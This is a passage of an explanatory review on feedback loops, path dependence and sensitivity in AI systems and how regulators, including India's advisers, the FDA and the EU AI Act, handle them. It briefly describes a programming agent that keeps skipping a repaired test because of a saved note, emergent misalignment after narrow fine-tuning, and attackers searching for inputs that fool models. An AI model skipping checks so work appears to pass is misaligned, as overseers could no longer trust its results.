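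If crime is equally common in both areas, this is an ordinary Pólya urn, except that on some turns nothing is added. When each area starts with one record, the share of patrols sent to A can settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. The program never detects that the areas have the same crime rate, because it receives no data about the area the officer doesn't visit.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result in the long run is more extreme. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of records and λ_A and λ_B the chances of finding a crime on a visit. The probability that the next record comes from A is

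n_A × λ_A / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

Ensign and colleagues show that if the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the share of patrols sent to B eventually approaches 100%, whatever happens at the start. This is a runaway feedback loop, but its long-run outcome isn't path-dependent.

The long run can be extremely long, however. If the areas start level and we ignore chance, then

n_B / n_A = (factor by which A's records have grown)^0.1

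For B to receive 90% of the patrols, this ratio must reach 9, so A's records must grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Over any realistic period, early chance events would therefore matter much more than the difference in crime rates.

Larger differences take effect faster, especially if the program discards old data. The researchers simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Within 1,000 days, the urn was sending nearly every patrol to the first district, although it had only 56.7% of the crime.

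They also simulated PredPol, a program then used by the police in Los Angeles and other cities. It made its predictions from the previous 180 days of records. Over 300 simulated years, its allocation of officers varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the officers go, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

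The remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from the area that gets more visits. If officers spend 90% of their time in A, the program ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records are then proportional to the true crime rates. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol settled around the correct shares after this correction.

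These results assume that officers record crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if they don't. The results also come from simulations. Researchers can't measure path dependence in real policing this way, because they would need several copies of the same city with different early records.

### Recommendations and the Music Lab

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because they learn mostly from people's responses to their own recommendations. In 2018 Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated recommenders that trained on choices their own suggestions had influenced. The simulated users became more alike without getting recommendations that suited them better. This shows that feedback can distort behaviour, but it doesn't establish path dependence, because every rerun could push people towards the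 same items regardless of chance early events.

One experiment with people repeated the same process several times. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a music website called Music Lab and reported the results in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of several separate groups. One group saw no information about other people's choices. In eight others, which the researchers called worlds, visitors saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

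The same songs differed widely in popularity from one world to another. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th when visitors chose independently, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Popularity was more unequal and less predictable when the site listed the songs in order of downloads than when it arranged them in a grid, so the design of the page affected how much early accidents mattered.

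Quality still limited the outcomes, since songs that were popular with independent listeners seldom did badly and unpopular ones seldom did well. In a later experiment, the researchers reversed the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept their false status, but the very best eventually recovered. The market therefore behaved more like a Pólya urn in which some colours have an advantage than like a plain one, in which every share is equally likely.

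Music Lab is good evidence that social influence can make success depend on early accidents. But it used only a counter, not a learning algorithm, and its visitors chose once among unfamiliar songs. A commercial recommender tailors its suggestions to each user and adjusts them over months or years, so its effects could be stronger or weaker than Music Lab's. An equivalent experiment would keep several versions of the recommender separate and train each on its own users, which only the recommender's owner could easily do.

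### When repeated retraining settles down

Retraining sometimes erases the effects of early accidents. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when it is certain to do so. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default on a loan charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

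Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use that model. Each round of retraining finds the weights that best fit the data produced by the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If the weights move by one unit, the data move by at most ε.
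- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the loss is a steep-sided bowl.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if two different models are each retrained once,

gap after retraining ≤ (ε × β / γ) × gap before

If ε is less than γ/β, the gap shrinks with each retraining, and repeated retraining converges to the same stable model whatever the starting point.

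For a simple example, suppose the bank makes one forecast, θ, of the share of its borrowers who will default. With the loss (θ − y)²/2, where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, both β and γ are 1. The best forecast is therefore the default rate the bank has just observed. Suppose that its forecasts affect interest rates in such a way that

actual default rate = 2% + 0.5 × θ

Here ε is 0.5, which is below the limit of 1. A bank that starts with a forecast of 0% moves to 2%, 3%, then 3.5%, approaching 4%. One that starts at 20% moves to 12%, 8%, then 6%, and also approaches 4%. The final forecast is stable and accurate but harmful, because it causes half the defaults. Only 2% of borrowers would have defaulted if the bank had forecast zero.

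Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining never settles. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 each time the model is retrained. A traffic app would behave like this if drivers avoided a road whenever it predicted a jam there. Its forecast of a jam would keep the road clear, so after retraining it would forecast a clear road, and drivers would return and cause a jam.

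If we reverse the rule, so that the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at least one half, we get path dependence. This could describe a bank run in which customers withdraw their money whenever a failure looks likely. A forecast that starts at 0.4 moves to 0 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.6 moves to 1 and stays there. Both final forecasts come true, and which one we get depends only on the starting point. Under either rule, a tiny change in the forecast near one half can switch the outcome between 0 and 1, so no finite ε describes the response.

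*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work relies on this kind of limit on how strongly the data respond. The theorem also requires a loss shaped like a single bowl, which excludes many deployed models because the loss of a deep network has many valleys. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee is lost if any assumption fails, though retraining may still settle in practice.

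Estimating ε is also difficult because it requires knowing how people would react to a model that nobody has released. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they had to assume how applicants would change their behaviour to get a better score.

### Systems that stay fixed between releases

There seems to be no published count of deployed systems that update themselves continuously. Dohare and colleagues write that in almost all applications of deep learning, training stops before people use the network, giving ChatGPT as an example. Ash and Adams name finance, online advertising, recommendation and fraud detection as fields where models need constant updates. Even in these fields, an update may be a scheduled retraining, such as once a day, with a chance to test the new model before it replaces the old one.

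A chatbot with fixed weights can't drift as its users talk to it, but its behaviour can drift from one version to the next. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how developers revise deployed models in successive versions, and each revision risks damaging what earlier ones achieved. Some researchers have found that repeated training on text written by earlier models makes new models lose rare kinds of output or break down, which they call model collapse. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects such retraining with performative prediction and reports results similar to the earlier stability theorems.

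Current systems can also change while their weights stay fixed. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, their abilities lie partly outside the model, in stored memories and skills. Suppose a programming agent meets a faulty test and saves a note to skip it in future. The agent may go on skipping the test for months after someone has repaired it, while another agent with the same weights but no such note runs it every time. This path dependence is much easier to reverse than a change to the weights, because a person can read the note and delete it.

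Memory can also make a group of models path-dependent. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a game in pairs. Each model chose a name from a list, scored if its partner chose the same one, and remembered its recent rounds. Whole groups settled on a shared name without central coordination. Some names won more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference at the start. A small group of models that always used a different name sometimes overturned the convention. The researchers could run the game many times from the same start, which is rarely possible once a system has real users.

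## How the metaphor is used in debates about regulating AI

In debates about AI policy, people usually invoke the butterfly effect to argue that regulators can't know in advance which AI systems will be dangerous, because small changes can have enormous consequences. Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) make this argument at length in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. They want regulators to stop relying on ex-ante assessment, which means judging a system's risks before anyone releases or uses it.

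### The argument of the Indian working paper

Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister of India, wrote the working paper with Chirag Dudani, an assistant consultant there, and Pranav Sharma, a consultant at the Indian National Science Academy. The paper carries a notice that neither the Council nor the government endorses its facts, figures or opinions, but Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, attributes the framework to the Council. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the technology ministry favours a "light touch approach", while the working paper represents those in the government who want more regulation.

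Sanyal and Dudani had earlier published a shorter version of *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Hindustan Times. A summary in Swarajya's *'Distinct Regulatory Framework From US And EU'* (2023) shows that the column already included the comparison with the butterfly effect and the same five proposals.

The argument has four steps:

1. AI is a complex adaptive system, in which many parts interact and adjust to one another.
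2. In such a system, a small change can cascade into a disproportionately large effect.
3. Nobody can therefore reliably classify the risks of AI systems in advance.
4. Regulators should instead set limits that don't depend on predictions, then monitor AI systems and correct their course.

In the third step, Sanyal and colleagues criticise the European Union's AI Act, which assigns AI systems to four levels of risk. They object that a system that seems low-risk today may become high-risk tomorrow because its use, setting or abilities change. They also argue that the United States relies too much on voluntary promises by companies, and Britain on principles without legal force. They compare China's closed bureaucratic control with the handling of a laboratory in Wuhan, and treat as likely the disputed theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory.

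### Four meanings of one metaphor

Sanyal and colleagues use the butterfly effect to describe at least four different things.

| What the metaphor describes | Illustration in the paper | Nearest concept |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed data that lead to unfair outcomes | Facial recognition that makes more errors on darker-skinned women | A directed effect of training data |
| Parts of one system that affect one another | A search program that alters the design of a facial recognition network | Chaotic divergence, if the first change is tiny |
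| Failures that spread between systems | A small fault that infects a whole network of connected devices | Cascading failure |
| The long-run course of AI development | Technical variants that compete and spread, as in evolution | Path dependence |

They move between these meanings without saying so, going in a single page from neurons and ant colonies to the search program, and then to the conclusion that nobody can model the long-term course of AI. But we can infer very little about how an industry will develop from how a search program affects one network. According to the literature review *AI is Like…*, metaphors can strongly affect policy agendas and the success of legal rules, so such slips can have practical consequences.

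Sanyal and colleagues write that AI does not follow a "fundamentally deterministic path" and liken this to chaos theory, but chaos in Lorenz's sense occurs only in deterministic processes. Answers that vary because a program samples tokens at random are therefore not evidence of chaos.

### The source for the claim about bias

Sanyal and colleagues rely on Ferrara (2023) for their claim about skewed data. In *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrara argues that small biases at any stage of development can produce large and unexpected unfairness. He ran no experiments; he collects other researchers' findings about bias and describes them as butterfly effects.

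His main examples come from facial recognition, health care and hiring. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial recognition made more errors on women and people with darker skin. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool after it had learned from ten years of mostly male applications to favour men.

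These are well-known cases of harm, but Ferrara doesn't show that the initial bias was small in any of them. Ten years of mostly male applications are a large and consistent signal. Using cost as a proxy for medical need is a mistake about what to predict, and it affects every patient the algorithm scores. A model trained on the same data with a different random seed would probably have made the same kind of error. These are therefore directed effects, and a developer could have found them by comparing results across groups.

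To demonstrate a butterfly effect, researchers would have to change the training data slightly and compare the resulting models, as Black and Fredrikson did when they removed single records. Ferrara writes that a slightly skewed representation of a group in a large language model's training data can lead to substantial bias, but he gives no case in which it did.

Some of the research Ferrara cites fits the metaphor better, such as the predictive policing model by Ensign and colleagues and the work on adversarial examples. He concedes that larger initial biases might sometimes have less dramatic consequences.

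Ferrara's remedies include balanced data sets, measures of fairness, audits that alter a model's inputs, and monitoring after release. He also wants developers to check any change to the data or algorithm for unintended effects. He treats sensitivity as a reason to test more thoroughly, but Sanyal and colleagues cite him in a paper where they doubt the value of assessing risks in advance.

### Firebreaks, overrides and stock markets

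Sanyal and colleagues make five proposals. The best known is a system of guardrails and partitions. Guardrails would keep AI out of dangerous areas, such as decisions about nuclear weapons. Partitions would separate all AI systems from one another, even those that seemed harmless, as firebreaks divide a forest. Developers could run each system in a container, an isolated software environment. Sanyal and colleagues want to prohibit "super-connected" AI, but would allow companies to test new products under a regulator's supervision.

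The second proposal would give people the power to stop or redirect AI in critical infrastructure. Several qualified people would have to agree before a system took a high-risk action. The third would require regular audits, open licences for core algorithms, and a standard factsheet on each system's training data, performance and known limits.

Under the fourth proposal, the law would specify in advance who is liable when AI malfunctions, and companies would have to report failures in a standard form. The fifth would create a specialist regulator that monitors systems in real time. The regulator would keep a national register of algorithms and could also keep a register of unexpected events.

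Several of these proposals require the advance judgements that the authors reject, such as which infrastructure is critical and which actions are high-risk. The section on liability recommends "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level". Partitions avoid this problem only because they would apply to everything, which also makes them the most expensive proposal.

The paper uses financial markets as its model for regulating a complex adaptive system. Traders react to prices and to one another, and their reactions change the prices. Regulators can't predict the result, but they require audited accounts, limit how much traders can borrow, and hold directors personally responsible. Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading when an index moves beyond a set threshold.

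Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that markets have no equivalent of self-improving AI. The comparison with circuit breakers is also weak, because a stock exchange can watch an index, but no single number shows when AI in general is going wrong. A regulator would have to choose a measure for each use, such as the share of payments that a bank's system wrongly blocks. Circuit breakers are also automatic, so they're a better precedent for automatic shutdowns than for the human overrides that Sanyal and colleagues propose.

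Sanyal renewed the proposal on a podcast in July 2025, as Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025) reports. He argued that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, doesn't need to know where a share price is going, so an AI regulator shouldn't need to predict AI. He again called for overrides and audits, and suggested separating the AI used in finance from the AI used in infrastructure. Foreign companies would also have to explain how their systems work.

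Regulators can manage without forecasting individual prices, but they need to know how much prices normally move in order to choose a sensible threshold for halting trading. They can learn this even if the market is chaotic, because a chaotic system's averages can be predictable even when its exact path is not.

Sanyal also mentioned the outages of 2024, when a software update brought airports and cash machines to a standstill. He called this a failure of "static code" and warned that a failure in AI that nobody understands would be worse. The outages are good evidence that faults spread through connected systems. But the software involved didn't learn or adapt, so the case for partitions doesn't depend on AI being a complex adaptive system.

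### Matthan's reply

Sanyal and colleagues thank Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, in their paper. The month after its release, he responded in Mint with *CAS Regulations for AI* ("CAS" stands for complex adaptive system). He called the paper's framing "refreshingly novel" because, he argued, regulators who respond to each harm as it appears will always be behind. He supported its proposal for a specialist regulator that can change its rules quickly, but objected to the other four proposals.

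He thought partitions were sound in theory but almost impossible to introduce now. Developers build AI from shared modules and customise only the upper layers for each product. Engineers could still isolate weapons or power grids, but they would have to build the AI for those systems from scratch and do without much of what already exists.

This objection combines two kinds of connection, shared components and links between systems. Two power companies can run copies of the same model on separate, unlinked computers. They share components, but a fault on one computer can't travel to the other. Systems can be separated in this way without rebuilding the model. Separation would be much harder to impose on products designed to connect services, such as an assistant that reads a user's email and books flights.

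Matthan similarly argued that it may be impossible to hold one person or company responsible for the result when services such as Zapier let people without programming skills combine several products. Sanyal and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among developers, operators and users, which is more realistic than finding a single culprit. In January 2025, Matthan questioned whether technical tools could establish a chain of liability. iSPIRT replied in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* that building legal duties into technology was the only practicable way to regulate AI at scale.

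His third objection was that people are too slow to supervise machines, and that one purpose of automation was to avoid biased human decisions. This is a good reason not to make a person approve every transaction. It is a weaker argument against an emergency stop, which an operator may need only rarely, though even an emergency stop comes too late if the damage takes only seconds.

Finally, Matthan argued that requiring AI to be explainable often reduces its performance. If an algorithm reads X-rays more accurately than a doctor, he would rather have the accurate diagnosis than an explanation. He accepted that explanations may be worth some loss of performance when life or liberty is at stake. But audits, factsheets and incident reports don't require an explanation of each decision, so his criticism doesn't apply to much of the transparency proposal.

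Business Today's account of the 2025 proposal includes no answer to these objections. In 2024 Matthan had compared an agile regulator with the principles-based regulation he had long favoured, but Matthan (2025), in *Use Assembly Theory to regulate evolving technologies*, conceded that abstract principles alone may not be enough for technologies this complex and closely integrated.

### Other uses of complexity theory

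Complexity theory can also support policies other than the Indian proposals. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) also describes AI as a complex system, but mainly uses the idea to argue for acting early. It criticises the EU's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, for largely leaving out failures that spread unpredictably.

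Kolt and colleagues argue that delay is dangerous when harm multiplies. If a fault in a trading program doubles the number of affected firms each day, waiting three extra days makes the damage eight times as large, while an additional safeguard costs about the same. Regulators should therefore be willing to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from tests for dangerous abilities. The argument applies only to harm that spreads, so regulators must first judge how closely a system is connected to others.

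They also want rules that adapt to new information, and oversight that works at a large scale. They side with Matthan on this last point, arguing that manual oversight may be ineffective when very many people and organisations use the same tool, so automated oversight may be necessary despite its flaws. The published version, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, makes the same three recommendations.

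In *A Networks-of-Networks Perspective on AI Policy*, Shur-Ofry gives an example of failures spreading between networks. In September 2003, a power failure in Italy cut off parts of the internet. The system that supervised the electricity network depended on the internet, so the power failure got worse and caused further internet failures. Railways, hospitals and financial services were also affected.

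Shur-Ofry concludes that a strict division between high-risk AI and everything else is questionable, since an error in an email program could reach a hospital. But she recommends improving the EU's risk assessment by adding a criterion for how connected a system is. In her view, a general-purpose model on the open internet can pose a greater systemic risk than one in a closed environment. She warns that research on connected networks is at an early stage.

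In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues are more cautious about what the theory can offer. Their paper, from the think tank New America, calls complexity a "useful heuristic" and leaves open whether it can help identify specific tools. They recommend an international observatory to track AI risks, and shared computing centres to reduce the power of a few companies. They also oppose any blanket exemption from liability, because lawsuits give developers feedback about harm.

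Other papers apply the idea to regulation itself. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats every new rule as a disturbance that changes people's incentives, often unpredictably. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* calls for modular rules that regulators can revise as they learn. In *Responsible governance of generative AI*, Janssen sees the technology and its social setting within organisations as changing together, which creates new uses that nobody planned.

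### Whether AI is a complex adaptive system

The first step of the Indian argument holds for some AI systems but not others. Kolt and colleagues quote Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact in ways that make the whole hard to infer from its parts. A large language model easily meets this definition, but that doesn't make it adaptive, because its weights adjust to one another during training and usually stay fixed after release.

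Recommenders that learn from users' clicks do adapt, as do groups of agents that remember past interactions, such as the models that settled on shared names in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. The description fits best when "AI" means the whole industry, including the developers, customers and governments that respond to one another. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) compares this system to economies and ecosystems, and concludes that the structural problem of governing it isn't new.

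LaForge and colleagues write that most biological, technological and human systems are complex adaptive systems. If so, the term could cover both a price comparison website and an autonomous weapon, and applying it to AI doesn't help a regulator judge how sensitive a particular product is, or to what.

The search program in the working paper illustrates the difficulty. It tries many designs for a facial recognition network, and an unexpected turn in the search could change the result considerably. But once the search and training end, the network is fixed and won't change when people start using it.

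### Whether small changes cascade

The second step also depends on the system and on what we measure. A flipped bit in training or a rounding error in text generation can change individual outputs, but average accuracy usually barely changes. Feedback after release can preserve early chance differences or cancel them.

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence that a narrow cause can have broad effects, though the cause was thousands of bad examples, not a tiny change. Kolt and colleagues cite this research when discussing cascades through connected systems, but bad behaviour spreading from one topic to another within a single model is a different process from a power failure spreading to the internet.

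AEI's *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic* begins with the many connected parts of the AI ecosystem, then gives the false statements of individual language models as an example. Such errors don't require those connections, since a model can make them on an isolated computer.

Cascades between systems don't require chaos. In a simple model, each failed system brings down R others on average, each of those brings down R more, and no system fails twice. If R is less than 1, the expected total number of failures is

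1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.5, one failure leads to an average total of two, counting the first. The total is 10 with R = 0.9 and 20 with R = 0.95. If R is above 1, the expected number of failures grows each round until few working systems are left. When R is near 1, connecting systems slightly more can therefore make cascades much larger.

The model shows why partitions could work. If they block a fifth of the paths along which failures spread, R falls from 0.95 to 0.76 and the expected total falls from 20 to about four. The model also supports Shur-Ofry's proposal, since regulators could try to estimate R from the connections between systems. Real networks are harder to analyse because failures can return to where they started, as they did in Italy.

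Partitions help less with the other meanings of the metaphor. Sanyal and colleagues also suggest placing them inside deep learning models, but don't explain how. A barrier between a bank's computer and a power company's computer doesn't correct biased training data or stop bad advice from changing a model's behaviour in every subject.

A partition also cannot protect separate systems from a flaw they already share. Kolt and colleagues warn that products built on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many uses, may fail together. If the bank and the power company use identical copies, an attacker who finds an input that fools one copy can use it against the other, even though the two are not connected. This risk comes from relying on a small number of models, and Shur-Ofry considers that reliance a reason for regulators to concentrate on the most powerful ones.

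## Whether sensitivity defeats rules and tests set in advance

Small changes to an AI system can have large effects, but that alone does not show that nobody can judge its risks before release. Opponents of ex-ante assessment argue that it does. Sanyal and colleagues, for example, hold that sorting systems by risk works only when the systems are static and predictable. There is a stronger version of the opponents' argument.

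Testers can't try every case, so when a model handles some prompts well, they expect it to handle similar prompts just as well. But if an extra space or a rounding error can change the answer, similar prompts may not get similar answers. After release, the model will also run on busier servers, receive updates and exchange data with other software, and any of these differences could change its answers too. A good test result would then apply only to the exact cases tested.

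However, testers can estimate how often a model fails, even if it responds very differently to similar prompts, by drawing prompts at random from those people really send. A polling company can likewise estimate an election result by picking voters at random, even if next-door neighbours vote differently. The failure rate must be the same in the test as in use, but testers don't need to predict any single answer. Sensitive systems can meet this condition. For example, networks trained with different seeds disagreed on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures, yet their accuracy hardly varied.

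### How many trials a test needs

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows how many trials it takes for this chance to reach 95%.

| Failure rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If 300 trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Smaller tests can mislead, since a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials without a failure. Measuring a rate also takes more trials than spotting a failure once. Testers need about 1,500 trials to estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

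A trial can be a new prompt, a repeated run or a newly trained copy of the model, and the result covers only the kind of variation that the testers sampled. Testing one model on 300 prompts does not show how a copy trained with another seed would behave. If one training run in ten goes badly wrong, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Developers can afford to train a small image classifier that many times, but not a frontier language model.

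### Failures that sampling misses

A service that answers ten million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail about ten times a day, but a test with 300 prompts has only a 0.03% chance of revealing the problem. Those ten failures matter far more if they are wrong drug doses than if they are odd film recommendations. Testers can improve their chances by drawing more prompts from the situations where failure would be most dangerous, if they know which situations those are.

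Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail instead of choosing them at random. In the early experiments on digit recognition, random noise caused no errors, while smaller changes found by searching fooled the network on every picture. That network would have had a perfect score on a test with random noise. Measuring how much effort a skilled attacker needs is more informative. Even random guessing can succeed if it is automated, because a program that tries a million random prompts has a 63% chance of triggering a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

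The formula also assumes independent trials. Suppose that testers write 30 questions and put each to the model ten times. If the model always passes or always fails a given question, these 300 trials are worth only 30, and the chance of catching a 1% failure drops from 95% to 26%. In less extreme cases, the effective number of trials for estimating the failure rate is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

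where m is the number of trials per question and ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models' failures mostly recurred when they saw the same question again, but failure on one question was a poor guide to failure on its close variants. Testers with a limited budget should therefore usually write new variants instead of repeating old questions.

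Running more trials doesn't help if the system changes after the test, because the rate was measured on the earlier version. This is the strongest argument against assessing systems in advance, and medical regulators have already had to deal with such changes.

### Locked and adaptive medical algorithms

A regulator that has approved a medical algorithm can require it to stay locked, so that the same input always gives the same result, or let it adapt as it learns from new patients. Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen called this choice the "update problem" in a 2019 article in Science, *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*. Locking keeps the algorithm as the regulator tested it, but gives up much of the benefit of machine learning.

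Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to focus on whether an algorithm is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. They recommended continuous monitoring rather than trying to plan every future change.

Two patients with almost identical scans can get different diagnoses from a locked algorithm if its decision boundary runs between them. An adaptive algorithm can also give them different diagnoses because it was updated between their scans. Locking prevents only the second kind of difference, and a locked algorithm may become less accurate as the hospital's patients and scanners change. Even if an algorithm has a low error rate, an equally accurate one might have diagnosed some of the same patients differently, which is called predictive multiplicity.

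The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has adopted a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. It had proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. In guidance that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for an AI device contain three parts:

- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
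- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each change must meet
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a plan for software that detects lung tumours might allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on scans from new hospitals, provided that it misses no more tumours than the old version on a fixed set of test scans. A change to the software's intended use, such as detecting heart disease, would fall outside the plan. Plans can cover automatic updates as well as those made by engineers.

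The FDA approves limits for the algorithm and a way to check that each new version stays within them. It can do this without predicting what the algorithm will learn, even if retraining changes individual diagnoses unpredictably. But the protection depends on the quality of the test. A fixed set of scans may not resemble those of next year's patients, and a manufacturer that tries many versions against the same scans will eventually find one that passes by luck.

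### Adaptive systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also covers systems that learn after release. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), includes the phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the Act covers fixed systems too.

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Predictive policing has this kind of feedback, because patrols produce the records that determine the next patrols. To act on this duty, developers need to recognise that the program's outputs affect its data, but they don't need to predict which district it would favour.

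Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, changes from continued learning aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This is much like the FDA's approach.

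The line between routine updating and substantial modification is hard to draw. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos, this is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, changes the weight of each score in the settings, or receives an update that replaces the underlying language model, though any of these could change who gets an interview.

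If the provider defined permitted changes broadly in the first assessment, later changes require less work, but the provider should have to supply more evidence at the start. EU guidance on product rules also lets manufacturers skip repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. This is reasonable for a machine with a new motor, but riskier for a neural network, because a narrow change can affect unrelated behaviour. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car advice, it gave harmful answers on other subjects.

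CERRE's hospital example shows a different gap. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The provider of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. This update is within the first system's approved plan. But the alarm system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from the scores it was tested on, and it may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

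If the old version rated 20% of patients as high-risk and the new one rates 10%, half of the patients who would have had sensitive alarms no longer get them. This is a directed effect, so the hospital could find it in advance by running recorded cases through both systems, first with the old version and then with the new one. The difficulty is more legal than technical, since each provider is responsible for its own product and CERRE leaves open who should be responsible for the combination.

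General-purpose systems fit these rules poorly because they have no assessed purpose to compare a change with. An assistant that summarises CVs for a personnel department may or may not have become a hiring system. An agent connected to a company's files might start ranking candidates without anyone deciding to use it that way.

None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the definition of an AI system, the duty on feedback loops or the rules on substantial modification.

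Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether gradual learning from new data counts as a design change. The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep an old design, even if a better one is available.

One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards on how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others appear, companies have no agreed measure of how sensitive to small changes a high-risk system may be.

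The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The 2026 amendment dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt monitoring to their products, but will probably make their failure rates harder to compare. The amendment also allows companies that use AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Without such data, they might not notice that a feedback loop was disadvantaging one group.

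### Flexible laws and stable laws

A law written for today's systems can become outdated even if it has good procedures for updating it. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, by the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, examines how far eight EU laws on digital technology allow for their own revision. The laws were adopted between 2022 and 2024 and include the AI Act and laws on online platforms, data, computer chips and cybersecurity. Schrepel assessed each against fourteen criteria, such as whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects and who can start a revision. The table gives the main counts.

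| Feature | Laws out of eight |
|---|---|
| Requires data on the law's effects | about 6 |
| Requires real-time monitoring | 1 |
| Requires reports that computers can process | 2 |
| Defines concrete indicators for judging the law | 2 |
| Lets anyone except the Commission start a revision | 0 |

Schrepel concludes that the EU collects information but has few ways to act on it quickly. Most of the laws come up for review every three to five years, and six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make revision optional. He recommends keeping basic rights and liability rules in stable legislation while letting technical thresholds change faster. He also wants national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups to be able to trigger a review when a measured value passes a set limit.

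His best example is the AI Act. The 2021 proposal sorted systems by level of risk, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The drafters had classified systems by purpose and didn't foresee a product with no single purpose. This was a real failure of foresight, but sensitivity to small changes didn't cause it.

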